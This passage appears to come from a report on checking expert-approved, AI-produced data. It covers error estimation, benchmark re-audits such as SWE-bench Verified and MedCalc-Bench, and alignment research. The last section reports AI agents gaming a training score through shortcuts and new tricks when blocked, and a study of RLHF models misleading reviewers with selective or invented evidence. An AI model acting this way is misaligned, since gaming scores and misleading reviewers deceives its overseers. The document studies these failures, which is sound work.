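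This works only if the errors the first expert found are no easier for the second expert to find than the rest, and usually they are easier. Suppose the table has 100 errors, of which 50 are obvious and 50 are subtle. Each expert independently catches 80% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, and so finds 50. They have 34 errors in common, 32 of them obvious. The estimated total is 50 × 50/34, or about 74, and the experts have found 66. The team would conclude that about 8 errors remain when there are 34.

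The two experts in this example never spoke to each other, so keeping reviewers apart is not enough to make the estimate accurate. A worse problem is that errors neither expert could recognise would not change the estimate at all, such as those that would arise if both had learned the same outdated definition of "software fault". The estimate can also be too high. For instance, if one expert looks mainly for software faults and the other mainly for faulty wiring, they would find few of the same errors.

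*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* tested capture-recapture estimates on data from real inspections of software documents. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, say the purpose of the estimates is to decide whether a document needs another inspection. Since the true number of remaining errors is probably higher than the estimate, a low estimate is weak support for stopping, but an estimate of 15 is a good reason to continue.

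Shared mistakes also limit a common way of making mappings. SNOMED International's *Validation and review* recommends that projects needing a high-quality map have two or more people match each entry independently. The project then accepts every match they agree on and resolves the rest. This catches one person's slips but accepts any wrong match that everyone chose.

### Which errors remain

Suppose the incident table has 60 copying errors, such as a cause taken from the wrong report, and 40 conceptual errors, which break the project's definitions. The expert catches 80% of the copying errors and 30% of the conceptual ones.

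| | Before review | Caught | After one review | After a second, equally good review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying errors | 60 | 48 | 12 | about 2 |
| Conceptual errors | 40 | 12 | 28 | about 20 |
| All errors | 100 | 60 | 40 | about 22 |
| Conceptual share | 40% | 20% | 70% | 89% |

Review removes 60% of the errors in the table and changes the mix of those that remain. Conceptual errors made up 40% of the total before the review and 70% afterwards. A second expert with the same skills would catch only 45% of the remaining errors, because most of the easy ones are already gone.

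The change matters to anyone who counts causes. Copying errors scatter rows more or less randomly among the causes, so some cancel out, but conceptual errors tend to push rows in one direction. If all 28 remaining conceptual errors are software faults entered as "operator error", a true count of 300 software faults becomes 272, and averaging won't correct it. A user comparing agencies could find a spurious difference if one agency's reports lead to this mistake more often than another's.

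The estimate also depends on which types of error the team planted. In this example, the expert finds 60 real errors. If the team had planted only copying errors, it would have measured a sensitivity of 80%, estimated a total of 75 errors and concluded that 15 remained instead of 40. Calculating each type separately avoids this: 48/0.8 gives 60 copying errors, and 12/0.3 gives 40 conceptual ones. A colleague has to sort the errors the expert finds by type to make this calculation possible.

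### How auditors word two levels of confidence

Auditors have long had to write short statements about checks that were not exhaustive. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has a new standard for sustainability reports, which cover matters such as a company's emissions and water use. It takes effect on 15 December 2026 and provides for two levels of confidence. The IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes reasonable assurance as high but not absolute, and limited assurance as substantially lower but still meaningful to users.

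IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) contains model wording for both:

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | "In our opinion", the report is fairly presented in all material respects | "Nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that it is not |
| Extent of the work | Enough to support an opinion | Less, and the auditor must state this |
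| Summary of the procedures | Not in the model report | Required, without overstating them |

Both kinds of report cover only errors large enough to influence users' decisions. They also state the limits of what the auditor checked. One example lists the sections and emissions figures that the conclusion covers, and others state that the auditor did not check some of the previous year's figures. Neither kind gives an error rate, so a reader can't use either in a calculation.

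Most companies that volunteer for such a check choose the weaker form, limited assurance. European law requires limited assurance for the companies it covers, and Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained CSRD factsheet* (2026) gives July 2027 as the deadline for a European standard on it.

Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Expectations*, tested whether readers understand the difference between limited and reasonable assurance. They showed 117 MBA students, standing in for ordinary investors, and 110 experienced auditors a fictional company's report on its water use, with either a limited or a reasonable assurance statement. The students noticed the difference, since they were less confident in the report with limited assurance, but they were still more confident in it than the auditors were. With reasonable assurance, this gap disappeared. Participants had to answer questions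 about the assurance level correctly before continuing, so inattention can't explain the result.

Describing the work in more detail may not help much. In *Communicating Assurance Using Practitioner-Customized Procedures*, an experiment on assurance for greenhouse-gas figures, Vera-Muñoz, Gaynor and Kinney (2020) varied whether the statement included or explicitly excluded a procedure essential for reasonable assurance. This did not significantly change readers' confidence, but positive wording of the conclusion and the label "reasonable assurance" both increased it. A team that writes "validated" at the top of a page and explains the limits underneath should therefore expect many readers to remember only "validated". Putting the error limit in the headline seems sensible, though neither experiment tested a statement containing a number.

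### Labels on single entries

An auditor's statement covers a whole report, but a user of the incident table may want to know how well someone checked one row. The Gene Ontology, a large database of what genes do, attaches an evidence code to every entry. Its *Guide to GO evidence codes* groups the codes into six categories, including experiments, computational analysis and statements by authors. IDA means that a cited paper reports a direct laboratory test. IEA means that software produced the entry and nobody reviewed it individually, although people have usually assessed the method.

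Human review covers only a small part of such a database. When the consortium published *A guide to best practices for Gene Ontology (GO) manual annotation*, people had made 1.1 million of the database's 126 million annotations, less than 1%. The other 99% remain useful because the codes distinguish them from expert work. The Alliance of Genome Resources' *Evidence codes* explains that users can filter entries by type of evidence.

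The incident table could have similar codes for "expert read the report and kept the cause", "expert read the report and changed the cause", "AI critic passed the row" and "model only". A researcher studying sabotage could then drop the rows that no person had checked. But a code shows only where an entry came from. An expert who misses two thirds of the errors would mark many wrong rows as expert-reviewed, so users also need an error rate for each code.

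### Review fields for mappings

SSSOM, the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings, is a format for tables that link one vocabulary to another. It has fields for who made each link, how they made it and who reviewed it. The terms for the method come from Mapping Commons' *Semantic Mapping Vocabulary*, whose June 2026 release distinguishes links made by a person, by a language model and by an AI agent that plans its own steps. In the vocabulary's example of a review, a person judges the link independently.

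The reviewer's name goes in SSSOM's *reviewer_id* field, which is for people or groups who "reviewed and confirmed" the link. The *review_date* field holds the date and requires a named reviewer. Neither field records whether the reviewer read full definitions or only names, or how many errors that person usually catches.

Version 1.1 also added SSSOM's *reviewer_agreement* field, in which the reviewer enters a number from −1 (certainly wrong) to 1 (certainly right), with 0 for "not sure". SSSOM's *Confidence* page proposes a formula that combines this number, *r*, with the creator's confidence, *c*:

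(1 − |*r*|) × *c* + |*r*| × (*r* + 1)/2

If the reviewer is unsure, the result is *c*. As the reviewer becomes more certain either way, the result depends more on the reviewer's view and less on the creator's confidence, which has no effect at 1 or −1.

In one of SSSOM's own examples, software matched the disease Rocky Mountain spotted fever to a vaccine against it because their names are similar, and gave the link a confidence of 0.65. If a reviewer put their name to this link but left the agreement field empty, programs following SSSOM would read the empty field as 1. The combined confidence would then rise to 1, and the wrong link would look certain. It would be safer to treat an empty field as "not stated".

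Combining several sources can also make a result look more certain than it is. sssom-pydantic's *estimate_confidence* tool has an option that treats the sources as independent. With this option, two sources with 70% confidence each give a combined confidence of 91%, even if both are copies of the same model. The tool also offers a plain average, which would give 70% here.

For whole mappings, SSSOM recommends reviewing a random sample of at least 50 to 100 links and reporting the share that is correct. A reviewer who finds all 50 links in a sample correct would report 100%, but the true error rate could be 5.8% if the reviewer catches every error in the sample, and about 17% if the reviewer catches 35% of errors.

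### A certificate for the incident table

The team can now write a statement for the incident table that gives an error limit and, as an auditor would, states the review's scope and exclusions. Suppose an expert has finished correcting the table. A second expert then checks 600 random rows of the corrected version and finds no errors. The team has already measured the second expert's sensitivity by planting 150 errors, 25 in each of the last six monthly tables.

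| | Certificate | "Validated by experts" |
|---|---|---|
| Result | At most 27 of the 2,000 causes are wrong (1.4%), with about 92% confidence | Not stated |
| Scope | The "cause" column in version 3 of the table | The whole table, by implication |
| Meaning of "wrong" | The cause contradicts the report or the project's written definitions | Not stated |
| Reviewer | A named specialist in industrial accidents who did not build the table | Experts, unnamed |
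| What the expert saw | The full report, the definitions and the model's entry | Not stated |
| Sample | 600 rows, chosen at random after all corrections, with no errors found | Not stated |
| Time | 8 hours over four days, or 48 seconds a row | Not stated |
| Sensitivity to planted errors | Wrong source: 45 of 50. Misreading: 35 of 50. Broken definition: 25 of 50 | Not stated |
| Exclusions | Reports missing from the table, including 100 poor scans; the accuracy of the reports themselves; the error rate for any single cause | None |

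If the reviewer were perfect, finding no errors in a sample of 600 would limit the error rate to 0.5%. The remaining errors could all be broken definitions, the kind the expert catches least often (25 of 50), so the team uses that sensitivity. Allowing for chance, it could be as low as 37%, which raises the limit to 0.5% / 0.37, or about 1.4%. The confidence is 92% rather than 95% because there is a 5% chance that the sample was unusually clean and a 2.5% chance that the expert's true sensitivity is below 37%.

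Seeing the model's entry may have made errors harder for the expert to notice. The limit accounts for this if the expert could also see the entries when the team measured sensitivity. It doesn't account for real errors being harder to catch than planted ones.

A user can work out whether the certificate is good enough for a particular purpose. Someone counting all software faults can probably tolerate 27 wrong rows, but someone studying the ten cases of sabotage can't, because all ten could be among the 27, a risk stated in the last exclusion. A user who needs an error rate below 1% can see that this review doesn't establish one, and that the expert would have to check about 820 rows without finding an error to do so.

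The table from the start still had 65 wrong rows after the expert's review. The team could have published it as "validated by experts", but it would almost certainly not have qualified for this certificate. A sample of 600 would contain about 20 of the wrong rows, and even an expert who catches only 37% of errors would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing them all.

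## Auditing work that experts have already approved

Suppose a team published the incident table a year ago as "validated by experts", and a researcher now wants to build on it. The team planted no errors during the review, so nobody knows how many real errors the expert missed. To find out, the researcher can audit the approval by rechecking part of the table more carefully than the first expert did.

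### Setting up the audit

The researcher draws a new random sample of 300 rows from the published version. Rechecking the rows flagged in the first review would make the table look better than it is, because the team has probably corrected them already.

The auditors should not see the first verdict, which in this case is the published cause. The researcher therefore hides the column of published causes and asks two specialists to work out each cause from the source report. The specialists also need more time than the first expert had. If they work at the same pace from the same material, they will probably miss many of the same errors.

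A program then lists the rows where an auditor's answer differs from the table. Some of these differences will be the auditor's own mistakes. The table has 65 wrong rows in 2,000, so the sample should contain about 10 wrong rows and 290 correct ones. If an auditor answers 2% of the correct rows wrongly, that adds about 6 false disputes. Counting all 16 differences as errors in the table would give an error rate of 5.3% instead of 3.3%.

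The team therefore needs a rule for settling disputes, written down before the audit starts. For example, a third specialist could see the competing causes without knowing which one the table contains, and choose between them using the project's definitions. The specialist should be allowed to answer "undetermined". The people who made the table may know something the auditors don't, so they should have a chance to reply. But if they reply only about rows marked as wrong, their replies can only lower the error count, so the third specialist should also review some rows that nobody disputed.

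Ten errors in 300 rows give an estimated error rate of 3.3%, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 6.0%, or about 36 to 120 wrong rows. If the team kept the model's original output, the researcher can also estimate the first expert's sensitivity. The expert corrected 35 rows and an estimated 67 errors remained, so the expert caught roughly 35 of 102, or 34%. Planted errors could have provided a similar figure a year earlier, but this one is based on the model's real mistakes.

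### Three approved datasets

Auditors have re-examined several well-known benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with reference answers that researchers use to score AI models. Experts had reviewed the three benchmarks below before most people used them.

| | Humanity's Last Exam | SWE-bench Verified | MedCalc-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made it | Specialists wrote the questions and answers | Programmers wrote the bug reports, repairs and tests | Models extracted facts from patient notes, and scripts calculated the answers |
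| First review | About 3 to 5 minutes per question | Three developers per task | Manual review of the test questions |
| What the re-audit covered | Biology and chemistry questions | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because a model often failed them | All 1,047 test questions by AI, 50 of them also by physicians |
| Share found faulty | About 29% | 59.4% of the 138 | At least 27%, mostly on the AI's judgement |

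Only MedCalc-Bench had labels that models helped make, so the other two can't show how often models make mistakes, or which kinds. They do show how much a review can miss when specialists have little time or have to imagine how a task might go wrong. Those conditions are just as common when the author is a model.

### A few minutes per question

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very hard questions on more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote them, attracted by $500,000 in prizes and the chance to be a co-author. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored the questions and suggested improvements, and then organisers and selected reviewers approved the final set.

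The instructions gave an estimate of 3 to 5 minutes per review. Reviewers were supposed to check whether the answer made sense, but could skip this if they lacked the knowledge or would need more than five minutes to solve the question. An approval under these rules is therefore stronger evidence about a question's style and difficulty than about whether its answer is correct.

In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It found about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

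The way the organisers selected questions probably added to the problem. A question reached a human reviewer only if several AI models failed to give its official answer. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter. A model that answers correctly is still marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. Suppose 1,000 submitted questions include 50 with wrong official answers, and the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21% before any expert has seen them.

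#### How many experts have to object

The share of faulty questions also depends on the rule for settling disagreements. Phan and colleagues had several experts review biology, chemistry and health questions, and gave each question's author a chance to reply. They found expert disagreement on about 18% of the questions. The figure rose to 25% when they counted every question that even one expert objected to, a rule they describe as close to the outside audit's approach.

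They have good reasons to prefer the lower figure. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a crucial source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. Some questions also draw on a contributor's own experiments, which outsiders can't easily confirm from the literature. But a question that outsiders can't confirm is a poor basis for scoring a model, even if its answer is right. Even under the more lenient rule, the experts disputed nearly one question in five.

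Phan and colleagues estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set, based on two audits of 300 questions each. After the first audit, they removed or revised questions with similar problems throughout the dataset. They then drew a new sample for the second audit, as a team should after any repair.

#### All 2,500 questions

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the entire set. Specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. AI models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions as originally published. For faulty questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams each proposed a correction, and an expert chose one or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed in the dataset, labeled "uncertain", with a note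 of the expertise needed to resolve them.

The 73% figure doesn't mean that 73% of the questions were wrong. Zhai and colleagues accepted a question unchanged only if they found no serious ambiguity in it, which is a stricter test than having the right answer. They also placed questions in the uncertain group if the subject lacked firm standards for judging correctness, or if they didn't have the right specialist. With the uncertain label, users can at least see which questions nobody has settled, which they couldn't do if the team had been forced to mark every question "right" or "wrong".

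Eight AI models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, the gain was 30 to 40 points. Some of this gain comes from the method, because the auditors used models' answers as evidence of errors. The specialists could also see the official answers while judging them, so anchoring may have led them to accept some wrong ones.

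### Re-examining only what looks wrong

Auditors with little time often start with the items that look suspicious. Suppose a newer model disagrees with 200 of the 2,000 rows in the incident table, and the auditors find that 40 of those 200 are wrong. Another 25 errors are among the 1,800 rows nobody checked, so the true error rate for the table is 3.25%. The rate among the suspicious rows is 20%, about six times too high. Dividing the 40 known errors by all 2,000 rows gives 2%, which is too low because it leaves out the other 25.

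The auditors can correct this by also checking a random sample of the other 1,800 rows and weighting the two groups by size, as with the poor scans.

SWE-bench Verified shows what happens without that second sample. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real repair to open-source software. A model must change the code to fix a described problem, and tests written for the original repair check whether the change works.

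OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the first review. The company recruited 93 developers to examine 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each one separately. It removed a task if any of the three raised a serious objection. This rule eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and the final 500 came from the rest.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the re-audit. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 approved tasks, and another team checked every objection. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

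- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on a detail that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a working repair with a different name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description mentions a single problem, but the tests come from a repair that fixed three.
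- The other 7 had various faults.

OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct work cause this kind of failure, so the 59.4% of these tasks found to be flawed is far too high an estimate for the whole benchmark unless the other tasks are just as bad. The audit does establish a minimum of 16.4%, which is 82 flawed tasks out of 500 if the other 362 are all sound.

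With a little more work, the engineers could also have estimated an upper limit. If they had examined a random 60 of the other tasks and found no faults, the rule of three would limit the error rate in that group to 5%, or about 18 tasks. The total number of faulty tasks would then be between 82 and 100, assuming the engineers missed nothing.

#### Tasks that models solve can be faulty too

An earlier estimate was much lower. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found 85 tasks that none of the five best systems of the time could solve. They checked 40 of these and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

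Brand and Denain concluded that the true share of faulty tasks was probably between 5% and 10%, assuming that tasks most systems could solve were sound. OpenAI's minimum of 16.4% is well above that range, even though Brand and Denain deliberately judged strictly. Six engineers reviewing each task probably found faults that a smaller team had missed.

The assumption about solved tasks is also doubtful, because a faulty task can look sound when a model has memorized the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only" that was not in the task description. The model's reasoning included the software version that introduced the parameter, so it had probably learned this in training.

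The opposite fault, accepting a wrong repair, is even less likely to attract attention. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original repair changed, so a model's repair can pass and still break something elsewhere. Such a task looks easy, so an audit of failures would not include it.

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Five months later, OpenAI also audited that benchmark's 731 public tasks. An AI pipeline flagged 200 as broken and human reviewers identified 249, so the pipeline missed at least 49 of those the reviewers found. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation, as The Decoder reports.

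### When models helped make the labels

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can calculate a medical score, such as stroke risk, from a patient's notes. To create the reference answers, GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and scripts did the arithmetic. Khandekar and colleagues (2024) described the benchmark's test questions as manually reviewed.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, re-audited the 1,047 test questions in three steps:

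1. The model Gemini 2.5 Pro examined each answer and the record of how the benchmark's creators had derived it. It did this five times per question. In 279 cases (26.6%), at least four of the five runs found a serious fault.
2. Five more runs of the same model calculated each score from the notes alone, without seeing the original answer. They reached sufficient agreement on 887 questions. For 286 of these, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, or was that the notes did not allow a calculation. That is 27.3% of all the test questions.
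3. Three physicians, all co-authors, recalculated 50 of the most disputed scores, mostly without seeing either answer. Each question went to one physician.

The physicians' results matched the new answers on 37 of the 50 questions and the original answers on 10. This is strong evidence that the new answers are better where the two differ most. The questions came from the top of a list ranked by disagreement, so the results don't show that 80% of all the original answers are wrong.

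The evidence for the 27% figure is weaker. The first two steps gave almost the same result, but both used the same model, which could misread a scoring rule the same way each time. The true figure could also be higher, since the 160 questions on which the runs' answers differed may include many errors. The physicians did not check a random sample of the questions where the old and new answers agreed, so the audit reveals little about mistakes the two share.

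#### Where the errors came from

Ye and colleagues give an example of each main type of error. In the first, GPT-4 seems to have confused two blood measurements, haemoglobin and albumin, and recorded a value that no living patient could have. In the second, a script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one item twice. In the third, the question required a correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, but this patient's blood sugar was low.

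An expert comparing answers with patient notes could catch the first and third errors one at a time. The second is easier to find in the code, where a single mistake can affect every answer a calculator gives. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, audited the calculators and fixed more than 20 errors. A specialist could read the formulas for all 55 calculators in less time than it takes to recalculate 1,047 scores.

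Krohn-Grimberghe also found that GPT-5.2 could reach 95% to 97% accuracy when it had the calculator's specification, which suggests that far fewer than 27% of the benchmark's answers are wrong. Corrections may explain part of the gap, since Ye and colleagues audited the original version and the benchmark's creators have since released updates. A model that follows the same specification as the script will also tend to reproduce the script's answer, even when the specification is wrong.

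The errors affected training as well as test scores. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones. On the 50 questions that physicians had checked, the first copy reached 38.4% accuracy and the second 51.9%. The gap would be narrower on typical questions, because these were the most disputed, but anyone who trained a model on the approved answers still taught it some of the errors.

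### Fabricated references that passed peer review

Auditing most artifacts requires specialists, but almost anyone can check whether a cited work exists. Language models sometimes invent references with plausible authors and titles. When one appears in a published paper, the reviewers either missed it or never looked for it, so it tests their review much as a deliberately planted error would.

A 2026 audit in *The Lancet* examined 97.1 million references and identified 4,046 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. That is one reference in 24,000, or roughly one paper in 860 if a typical paper has 40 references.

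GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, found 100 fabricated references in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. That is about 1% of accepted papers, a higher share than the previous audit found. The two audits covered different fields and used different methods, so the difference doesn't show that NeurIPS reviewers were less careful.

The low overall rate in the *Lancet* audit means that a reference picked at random very likely exists. It doesn't show that peer review catches fabricated references, because nearly all of the 97.1 million references were genuine before any reviewer saw them. Measuring the reviewers' sensitivity, the share of fabricated references they caught, would require knowing how many they caught in submitted manuscripts. The published papers are equally consistent with reviewers catching 400 and missing 4,046,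 a sensitivity of 9%, or catching 36,000 and missing the same number, a sensitivity of 90%.

#### Whether anyone had asked reviewers to check

Journals usually ask referees whether a paper cites the relevant work, but seldom expect them to look up every reference. A referee who approves a paper with an invented reference may have done everything the journal asked. In that case, the mistake lies with readers who assume that peer review includes checking every reference.

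NeurIPS is a fairer test because, according to a statement it made after GPTZero published its findings, it had told its 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations (material invented by a model). Still, flagging the hallucinations they notice is a much smaller task than searching for 50 titles. The conference also said, correctly, that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. But an invented reference shows that the authors did not check that part of the text, and it gives readers reason to examine the rest more closely.

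Software can do most of this work. A program can look up every cited title in a database before a paper reaches a referee, leaving people to check the few it can't find, some of which will be misprints or obscure books. The referee's time is better spent checking whether a real source supports the sentence that cites it. Neither audit counted real sources that don't support the claim. These errors are harder to notice, as are numbers taken from the wrong experiment, which appeared in AI-written papers that failed integrity checks.

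### Counting errors in published papers

AI reviewers can also search approved papers for other kinds of mistakes. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published machine-learning papers, such as errors in formulas, calculations and tables. The checker reported an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper for NeurIPS 2021 and 5.9 for NeurIPS 2025.

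Human experts then examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, which gives the checker a precision of 83.2%. If that figure holds for the 2025 NeurIPS papers, about 4.9 of the 5.9 reported mistakes per paper were real.

Most of the mistakes were fairly minor, so they don't show that the reviewers should have rejected the papers. The increase may not mean that reviewers have become less careful either, since longer papers with more formulas have more room for mistakes. But the result does show that "peer reviewed" doesn't mean somebody checked every equation and table.

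## Approving AI-assisted alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, and developers use the results to decide whether a new system is safe to release. If an expert approves flawed research, developers could release an unsafe system that does serious damage before anyone audits the approval. It may then be too late to correct the mistake, whereas researchers could still correct the faulty answers that auditors found in Humanity's Last Exam and MedCalc-Bench.

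### What models produce and what experts approve

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe AI agents that already build test scenarios, monitor other models' output and run experiments to improve training methods. Models also write training data. Each kind of artifact asks the expert to approve a different claim:

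| Artifact | What the model does | What the expert approves |
|---|---|---|
| Test scenarios | Invents situations in which another model could lie or break a rule | A model with this fault would show it here |
| Graded transcripts | Reads records of another model's behaviour and marks misconduct | The grades follow the definition of misconduct |
| Training data | Writes examples of how a model should behave | Training on the examples has the intended effect |
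| Experiments | Proposes a method, writes the code and measures the result | The result supports the conclusion about safety |

Checking a single grade is fairly easy, but deciding what a whole set of grades implies is harder. Suppose a model writes 500 scenarios in which an AI assistant could hide a failed software test from its user, and the assistant admits the failure every time. If the expert confirms every grade, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% for the assistant's rate of concealment. That limit applies only to scenarios like these. If the assistant could tell that the scenarios were tests, it might behave differently in real use.

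### Nine agents and a training score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an open problem in alignment. The problem arises because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. To study this on a small scale, researchers train a larger, stronger model on labels from a small, weak one and look for methods that make the stronger model outperform the weaker one.

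The score, called "performance gap recovered", runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the larger one is right 90% of the time when trained on correct labels. A method that gets the larger model to 84% using only the small model's labels recovers 24 of the 30 percentage points, so it scores 0.8.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents scored 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. This was not an hour-for-hour comparison, because the agents worked for 800 hours in total. They could also submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked.

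The researchers had withheld the correct labels, but the agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a set of maths questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they didn't need the small model's labels. On a set of coding questions, they ran the programs to see which worked. They also repeated training with different random settings and kept the luckiest run. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

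The researchers then took two methods that the agents had developed only on the chat task and tried them on the maths and coding questions. Both methods worked on maths, but only the best one also worked on coding. The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Anthropic's own training system, with the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. The gain was half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they had not adapted the method well enough.

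An expert could reasonably approve the claim that the best method works on three datasets with small models. Approving it for a commercial model would require evidence that the project didn't produce. The usual safeguard of holding back some harder questions wasn't enough, because the shortcuts in maths and coding worked on those too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

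In a follow-up, Anthropic had agents devise training methods to counter ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. It also did better in Petri, an automated tool that holds long test conversations with a model. Success in a second kind of test is stronger evidence than a higher score on the first, but both tests are substitutes for observing the model in real use.

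### Combining results into an overall safety assessment

Before releasing a model, a developer has to use such results to estimate how likely the model is to be safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues define this overall safety assessment more narrowly, as the probability that the next model is not scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, makes eight numbered claims in its section on misalignment. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. Four narrower claims support it, covering Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to cause misalignment, the training of the current models, and the results of alignment tests. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

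An expert who signs an assessment like this has to judge whether each claim is true and how much they prove together.

### How approved research could still mislead

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-assisted alignment research could pass extensive human review and still lead a developer to release a dangerous model, even if the agents don't deliberately sabotage the research. Their argument has five premises, some better supported than others.

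#### Some judgements are hard to supervise

Bowkis and colleagues call a task hard to supervise if it lacks clear criteria for success and human judgement on it is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph meets only the first condition, because people can do it even if they can't define exactly what a bus looks like. In alignment research, hard-to-supervise tasks include deciding what a test result implies about behaviour outside the test, and combining many uncertain results into one estimate.

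A whole field can share a mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a substance called the aether carried light waves, despite having no good evidence for it. This example doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. More recently, scientists who rated criticisms of *Nature* papers disagreed more often about whether a criticism was significant than whether it was correct.

Disagreement alone doesn't establish the premise, because experts who know they are uncertain can say so. The greater danger is that they confidently agree on something false. Nobody can yet measure how often this happens in alignment research, because few questions about advanced models have known answers.

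#### Training for approval leaves the errors reviewers miss

If a team trains a model on an expert's corrections to the incident table, the model will learn to avoid the errors the expert catches. It may keep making the others. The new table could have fewer errors, but those left would be unusually hard for the expert to find.

Expert review would be less reliable if training made wrong answers more convincing. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. If the raters often approve plausible mistakes, this training rewards the model for making them.

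Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches models to mislead people. They hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge computer programs, with ten minutes for each. The participants judged output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

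| Task | Wrong answers that people approved | People's judgements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, with training on ratings for this task | rose from 41.0% to 65.1% | rose from 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Passages, with training on general chat ratings | rose from 46.7% to 70.2% | rose from 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programs | rose by 18.3 points | rose from 31.3% to 45.7% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. In the first row, the share of wrong answers that reviewers caught fell from 59% to 35%. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

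Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later re-examined the code, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the software had cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted the ratings never saw the passage. Under those conditions, the first model had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

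The critics repeated the version of the experiment that used general chat ratings, this time with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the experiment with human reviewers or the one with ratings for this task. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique that includes a reply from the original authors, is more cautious about the programming results. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut short, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if flaws in the set-up explained most of the effect in programming.

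The original researchers reply that many companies shorten text in training, and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to read it. That defence makes the experiment more relevant to experts who approve work without opening the sources, but less relevant to ordinary training. The result may still be fragile, because when the critics cut the passages again but kept the newer model, its accuracy was barely better than guessing and it still didn't gain reward by becoming less accurate.

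The premise is therefore plausible, but this experiment doesn't establish how large the effect is. The critics accept that rewarding approval can encourage models to mislead people, and already has in products trained on users' feedback. Hard-to-supervise research may be especially vulnerable because the reviewer often has no source that could settle the question.

#### Agents make mistakes that people don't expect

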